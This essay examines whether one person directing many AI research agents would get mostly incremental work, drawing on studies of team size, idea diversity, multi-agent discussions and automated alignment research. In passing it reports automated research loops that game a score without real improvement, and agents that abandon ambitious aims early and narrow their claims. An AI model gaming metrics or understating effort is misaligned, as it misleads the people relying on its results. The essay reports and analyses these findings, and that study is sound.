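METR's study of Anthropic covers a whole research organisation, where people use AI mainly as an assistant. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average as they would have been without AI. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models improved about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

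METR considered the employees' answers very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They came from informal polls that people answered with little effort, and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. The estimate for the models is also uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

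A twelvefold gain for individuals and a twofold gain for the company could both be real. If AI made 55% of the work twelve times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the work as a whole would go about twice as fast. Even if AI made that 55% instantaneous, the work as a whole would go only 2.2 times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic invoked it in June 2026, when it said human code review had become a constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Its engineers were then shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025, by the company's own count in *When AI builds itself*.

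The calculation doesn't show what the slow 45% consists of, or even whether it exists. Employees were rating their whole jobs and may have overestimated. How fast models improve also depends on computing power and on how hard the next improvement is to find. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause the speed-up, but a larger team of AI researchers would still need machines to run its experiments on. OpenAI reports that experiments per person reached a record in August 2026, and that its available computing power had also grown significantly since 2025. A thousand AI researchers sharing only enough machines for a hundred would spend much of the week waiting for them, however much time their lead had.

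## Whether large AI research teams would produce mostly incremental work

Even with enough time and computing power for a thousand AI researchers, a lead might get little more than small extensions of known results. The evidence on human teams suggests this argument:

1. Large or hierarchical human teams do more developmental work, which later authors cite together with the work it built on.
2. Their size or hierarchy causes this.
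3. The same cause operates among AI researchers.
4. One person with a very large AI team will therefore mostly extend known ideas.

The first premise depends on how one measures disruption. The second is unproven, because mature research questions may attract large teams, rather than large teams making the work cautious. The third needs a separate answer for each proposed cause, since some involve things that AI researchers don't have. The conclusion could also be true regardless of team size, if even a single AI researcher tends to do incremental work.

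### Careers, salaries and reputations

Large human teams may produce more incremental work because they have more careers and salaries at stake. AI researchers have no careers, and the lead can stop paying for them at any time. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, put the cost of running one AI researcher at about $4 an hour, excluding computing for its experiments. At that price, running ten of them day and night for a month on an idea that would probably fail would cost about $29,000. If career risk and payroll were the only causes of the human pattern, an AI team could take more risks than a human team of the same size.

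The human lead still has a career and a reputation to protect, though. A thousand AI researchers running all year would cost $35 million at the same price, and whoever pays that will want to see results. A lead who has to report progress every quarter has a reason to choose questions with dependable answers, as scientists with grants may do. The lead's caution would then affect the work of all thousand AI researchers at once.

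### Copies of one model

Conformity may be a bigger problem for AI teams than for human ones. People on a team may agree with one another to avoid conflict, but they have read different papers and had different teachers. Copies of one model learned from the same text, so they may arrive at the same idea even without communicating. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes part of the variety of ideas in human groups to members knowing different things, which is not true of separate sessions with a language model.

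Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, compared 11,683 ideas from published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences with ideas from nine language models. For each paper, they used a language model to extract the main idea and identify four to eight earlier works that it probably grew from. They gave the nine models the titles and abstracts of those works and asked each for a new idea. They also sorted all the ideas, human and AI, by the kind of gap each was meant to fill, such as a missing explanation, a contradiction or a lack of evidence.

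Only 12.1% of the human ideas were attempts to connect separate lines of work, compared with 47.1% to 64.2% of the models' ideas, depending on the model. The human ideas were about as varied as an even split among six of the seven kinds of gap, while the models' ideas were only as varied as an even split among three or four. Better models may not solve this, because in each of the three model families tested in two versions, the more capable version was slightly less varied in the gaps it chose.

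Some of the difference may come from the instructions, which told the models to find gaps across the papers provided and so encouraged ideas that connect those papers. The human ideas had also survived months of work and peer review, while the models gave their first answers. Finally, the study compared thousands of different authors with one model at a time. That comparison is relevant to replacing a whole field with copies of one model, but it doesn't show that a single scientist has a wider range of ideas than a model.

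If AI researchers do favour connecting existing work, their papers would probably score low on disruption, because later authors who cite a paper linking two results will often cite the results too. The same papers could still score well on novelty, so a lead who checked only for new combinations could miss the problem.

Outside science, *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found that sets of AI-generated ideas were less varied than sets of human ideas in all five datasets it examined, most of them about products or everyday objects. But in two studies of product ideas, *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* found that a model's ideas became more varied than people's when each session was given a different ordinary persona and the model was told to reason in steps. Product ideas only have to appeal to buyers, while research ideas also have to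 be workable, so this prompting may not work as well in research.

### What happens when AI researchers confer

Giving AI researchers a leader or more colleagues could narrow their ideas further. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested both in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* by having groups of AI agents discuss a topic and then write one research proposal. For each type of group, they ran 50 separate discussions on each of 20 topics. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many clearly different ideas a set of proposals contains.

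Leaderless groups of agents playing junior researchers produced the most diverse proposals of the five arrangements, with a Vendi score of 8.08. Groups of experts from different fields produced the least diverse, at 4.65, and groups in which a senior expert led juniors scored about as low. Groups that mixed senior, mid-career and junior roles came in between. The expert groups' proposals were slightly better, scoring 8.50 out of 10 for quality compared with 7.88 for the junior groups.

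Chen, Tong and colleagues conclude that authority narrows the search because agents align with the leader instead of criticizing them. This is less certain because, in one of their own comparisons, agents with no assigned roles, and so no leader, made proposals that clustered almost as tightly as those of the led groups. Some of the junior groups' variety may therefore have come from their roles rather than from having no leader. When the agents talked as equals, senior roles produced more variety than junior ones, so the narrowing seems to come from combining expertise with hierarchy.

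The evidence on group size is weaker. Chen, Tong and colleagues report that variety per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47 as groups grew from three agents to seven. Multiplying by the number of agents gives a Vendi score of about 3.1 for groups of three and 3.3 for groups of seven, so total variety hardly changed. Each discussion produced one proposal regardless of group size, so there was little reason to expect variety to rise in proportion to the number of agents. The result suggests that adding agents to a discussion is a poor way to get more ideas, but it doesn't show that bigger groups have fewer ideas.

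A team can also depend on one person's ideas. An AI team does if the human lead conceives all the work and the AI researchers only carry it out. If the AI researchers propose the questions instead, the team depends less on the lead's taste and more on the taste of one model, which may be no broader.

### A single agent with an open question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how AI agents do research when their progress can't be scored automatically. They took the central questions of two papers that people had submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet made public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when new data differ from what a model for tables of data can handle. For each question, they gave an agent running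 Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 of model use, computing power for experiments and permission to start helper agents. The original authors then reviewed the resulting paper as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering without help, including searching the literature and running hundreds of experiments. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early approaches, so poor starting ideas didn't cause the failure.

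Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims too soon, within the first ten hours. The agent on the personas question had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches, rejected all of them within fourteen hours after small tests, and then wrote a paper arguing that the thing it was looking for didn't exist. AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human authors, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also left more than half of their model budget unspent. David Africa, one of the human authors, observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded each one.

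The test covered only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own preferred answers. The agents had to submit a paper and couldn't report that they had failed, which may have encouraged them to write up negative results. Kirgis and colleagues add that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway AI progress is imminent, which could have affected how they read the logs. They repeated the second question with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and different software. That agent used up its budget in just over two days. It again ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new, although it did find a real dataset, while the first agent had relied mostly on artificial data.

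These papers weren't incremental advances, since their authors judged them not good enough to publish. But the way they failed would make a research programme more incremental, because bold ideas need more testing before they work. This happened without a large team or a career at risk, so it can be explained without assumptions about human teams. A human lead might correct it with little effort. Both agents made the decisive cuts in the first ten hours, and a lead who checked on them then could have told them to run a larger test before moving on. Nobody has tested whether that would have rescued either paper.

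### Many agents with a score to raise

AI researchers do much better when they have a score to raise. Chen, Wen and Kirchner studied ten known faults in language models, such as deceiving users or agreeing with their mistakes. For each fault, five AI researchers running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about 30 minutes and received a score on several public tests. They shared results on a forum and leaderboard, then tried again. Scores rose for all ten faults, and the best methods also helped on tests the AI researchers had never seen.

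Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the faults, spending up to eight hours on each method. The AI researchers' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen, Wen and Kirchner don't treat this as a direct comparison. The human researchers never saw a score and couldn't revise their methods. The AI result was also the best of about 150 scored attempts, which biases it upwards. Even if all 150 had been equally good and their scores had differed only by chance, the best would have scored about two and a half standard deviations above the average. The result is better evidence about the price of trial and error than about research ability. A full 48-hour run with five AI researchers cost about $960 in model use, while one human proposal could cost $1,200 in pay.

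The AI researchers mostly tried variations of the same method. To reduce agreement with users' mistakes, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own better answers, following a well-known earlier paper. For power-seeking, 95% trained the model to prefer some of its answers over others. This looks like the tendency to build on popular work that Wu and colleagues found in large human teams, and Chen, Wen and Kirchner also attribute the repetition to the dominant literature. But on two faults, the AI researchers switched to a different type of method when it scored better.

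They also tested whether people could supply the missing variety. In 30 runs, the AI researchers started from a human proposal, and in 30 others they chose their own direction. Both sets did about equally well. On one fault, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), some teams gave each of their five AI researchers a different human proposal. At the start, these teams' attempts were about as varied as if they had been split evenly among 3.7 of the eight known types of method, compared with 2.8 for teams whose members all started from the same proposal. The difference disappeared within about 20 attempts, and by the second half of the run all the teams were down to the equivalent of about 1.3 types.

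That is evidence against relying on a lead's ideas to keep a team varied, but only in this setting. All five AI researchers were trying to raise the same score and could see the same leaderboard, so it made sense to copy the top scorer. A lead who gave each one a different question would have removed that reason to converge. Convergence also may not have done any harm here, since runs that explored more widely didn't score higher. The risk is that a score can reward the wrong thing. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) describes automated research loops that settle on a few kinds of edit because those reliably raise the score, even when the system hasn't improved. In one of Chen, Wen and Kirchner's checks, a team that worked on a single test closed 71% of the gap to a perfect score on it, but closed only 2% of the gap on one related test and lost 12% on another.

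Changing the rules worked better than changing the starting ideas. In two further runs, an AI judge blocked proposals it rated as not surprising enough. The winning methods' novelty ratings rose from 39 to 64 out of 100 for agreeing with users and from 42 to 66 for power-seeking, compared with 36 and 41 for the best human ideas. The methods' scores were as good as before or better. In longer simulated conversations, the novel method was much safer on power-seeking but worse on agreeing with users. AI judges supplied all the novelty ratings, and they may rate as surprising only what is unusual for a model.

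### AI tools across the sciences

Scientists have used AI tools for decades, so their papers provide a much larger sample, although it covers people using AI tools, not AIs doing research. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) analysed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. James Evans, who co-wrote the original study of small and large teams, also co-wrote this one. The team trained a language model to identify papers that used AI, based on their titles and abstracts, and it found about 311,000.

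Hao and colleagues measured how much ground a set of papers covers by turning each paper's title and abstract into a point in space, with papers on similar subjects close together. They took random batches of papers and measured the distance from the centre to the farthest paper. Batches of AI papers covered 4.63% less ground than batches of other papers, and the narrowing appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70% of their subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that people were working on the same topics without building on each other's results.

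Larger teams can't explain the narrowing, because the AI papers had 19% fewer authors on average. Hao and colleagues' best explanation is that AI tools work best where data are plentiful, so people who use them move to those subjects. AI researchers that can work only on a computer might move to the same subjects, since they can't collect new samples or build instruments, though a human lead could order both.

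These papers mostly used older methods, such as programs that classify images, and the study can't establish that AI caused the narrowing. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that papers using AI scored higher on novelty and received more citations. Both results can be true, because each paper may combine its sources in a new way while the papers together cover fewer subjects. Someone who directs a thousand AI researchers is responsible for the whole set of papers, and could get too good an impression of it by reading them one at a time.

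### Three ways to arrange a thousand AI researchers

A lead could put all thousand AI researchers into one hierarchy or divide them into a hundred separate groups of ten. With separate groups, one person could set the questions for all of them, or each group could have its own human lead.

| | One hierarchy | 100 groups, one lead | 100 groups, 100 leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| People choosing questions | 1 | 1 | 100 |
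| Questions at a time | One or a few | Up to 100 | At least 100 |
| Human time per ten AI researchers in a 40-hour week | 24 minutes | 24 minutes | 40 hours |
| Author team, if everyone who works on a question signs the paper | Up to 1,001 | 11 | 11 |

The simplest argument against putting everyone on one question is that they would duplicate one another's work, as inventors do in Jones's model. If the number of new ideas grew with the square root of the number of researchers on a question, a thousand AI researchers on one question would have about 32 times as many ideas as a single researcher, while a hundred groups of ten on different questions would have about 316 times as many. The square root is only an example, and nobody has measured how many ideas AI researchers lose to duplication. But copies of one model seem more likely than people to duplicate one another's work.

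*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) also argues that a cautious "manager" agent in a hierarchy might stop a wild hypothesis before anyone could develop it, and that separate groups are better placed to innovate. The experiment with led and unled groups of agents gives this some support. But separation may also hurt results. When Chen, Wen and Kirchner removed the forum where AI researchers shared results, the best method closed 17% of the gap to a perfect score instead of 23%. They ran each version once, and repeated runs differed by more than that, so removing the forum could have had no effect.

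The two arrangements with a hundred groups differ in how independent the questions are, because one person's hundred questions will probably share more assumptions than a hundred people's. Suppose each question has a 2% chance of opening a new line of research. If the hundred questions succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87%. If they are variations on ten independent ideas, and all the variations of an idea succeed or fail together, the chance is 18%. If they all rest on one idea, it is 2%.

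Azoulay and colleagues found that after eminent life scientists died, outsiders moved into their subfields and built on different earlier work. By analogy, a single lead could keep a hundred groups within one view of the subject, even if each group chose its own methods. But a hundred leads would cost a hundred salaries, and they would add little independence if they all asked the same model for ideas or answered to the same manager. If the groups also run on one model, they may make the same mistakes, so agreement between them would be weak evidence that a result is right. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that AI safety research could contain systematic errors that both people and agents miss.

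The dispute over disruption affects only the comparison between the hierarchy and the separate groups. If small teams disrupt more, as Wu and colleagues found, the hierarchy should produce the most developmental work, but their data stop at about 50 members, far short of a thousand. If Huang and Xie are right, large teams are at least as disruptive as small ones, so the hierarchy's size should not make its work less disruptive. Leibel and Bornmann's results imply that size hardly matters. Under all three accounts, the two arrangements with a hundred groups should be equally disruptive, because their teams are the same size. The choice between one lead and a hundred therefore has to be based on other evidence, such as the studies of eminent scientists and of how similar AI ideas are.

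Measuring whether the work is incremental would also be difficult. In Kirgis and colleagues' test, the agents' papers had 36 and 16 references, while the human papers on the same questions had 69 and 52. If critics of the disruption index are right that short reference lists raise scores, AI papers with few references would look more disruptive than they are. A comparison of AI and human teams would have to account for the number of references.

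### When extending known ideas is the aim

Leads often want developmental work. A lead who knows a model's faults and has good tests for them needs many careful attempts to fix them, as in Chen, Wen and Kirchner's study. Researchers also need to repeat a surprising result, find its limits and make it useful, and such work can win a Nobel Prize, as Ketterle's did. A lead whose bold idea has just worked might reasonably put all thousand AI researchers on developing it.

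Galesic describes how, in human teams, an idea starts with a few people and attracts many more once it shows promise. The lead of an AI research team could work the same way, starting with separate groups on different questions and then moving AI researchers to whatever succeeds. Human labs change size slowly because people have contracts and projects to finish, but a lead could reassign AI researchers in an afternoon.

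That speed has a drawback, because disruptive papers often take longer to gain recognition. The agents in the open-ended test dropped their best ideas after a few small experiments. A lead who reassigned AI researchers every week based on early results would do the same on a larger scale, closing the groups with strange questions first. Giving some groups a fixed period in which nobody can reassign them would protect those questions, but it would also mean funding some work that fails.
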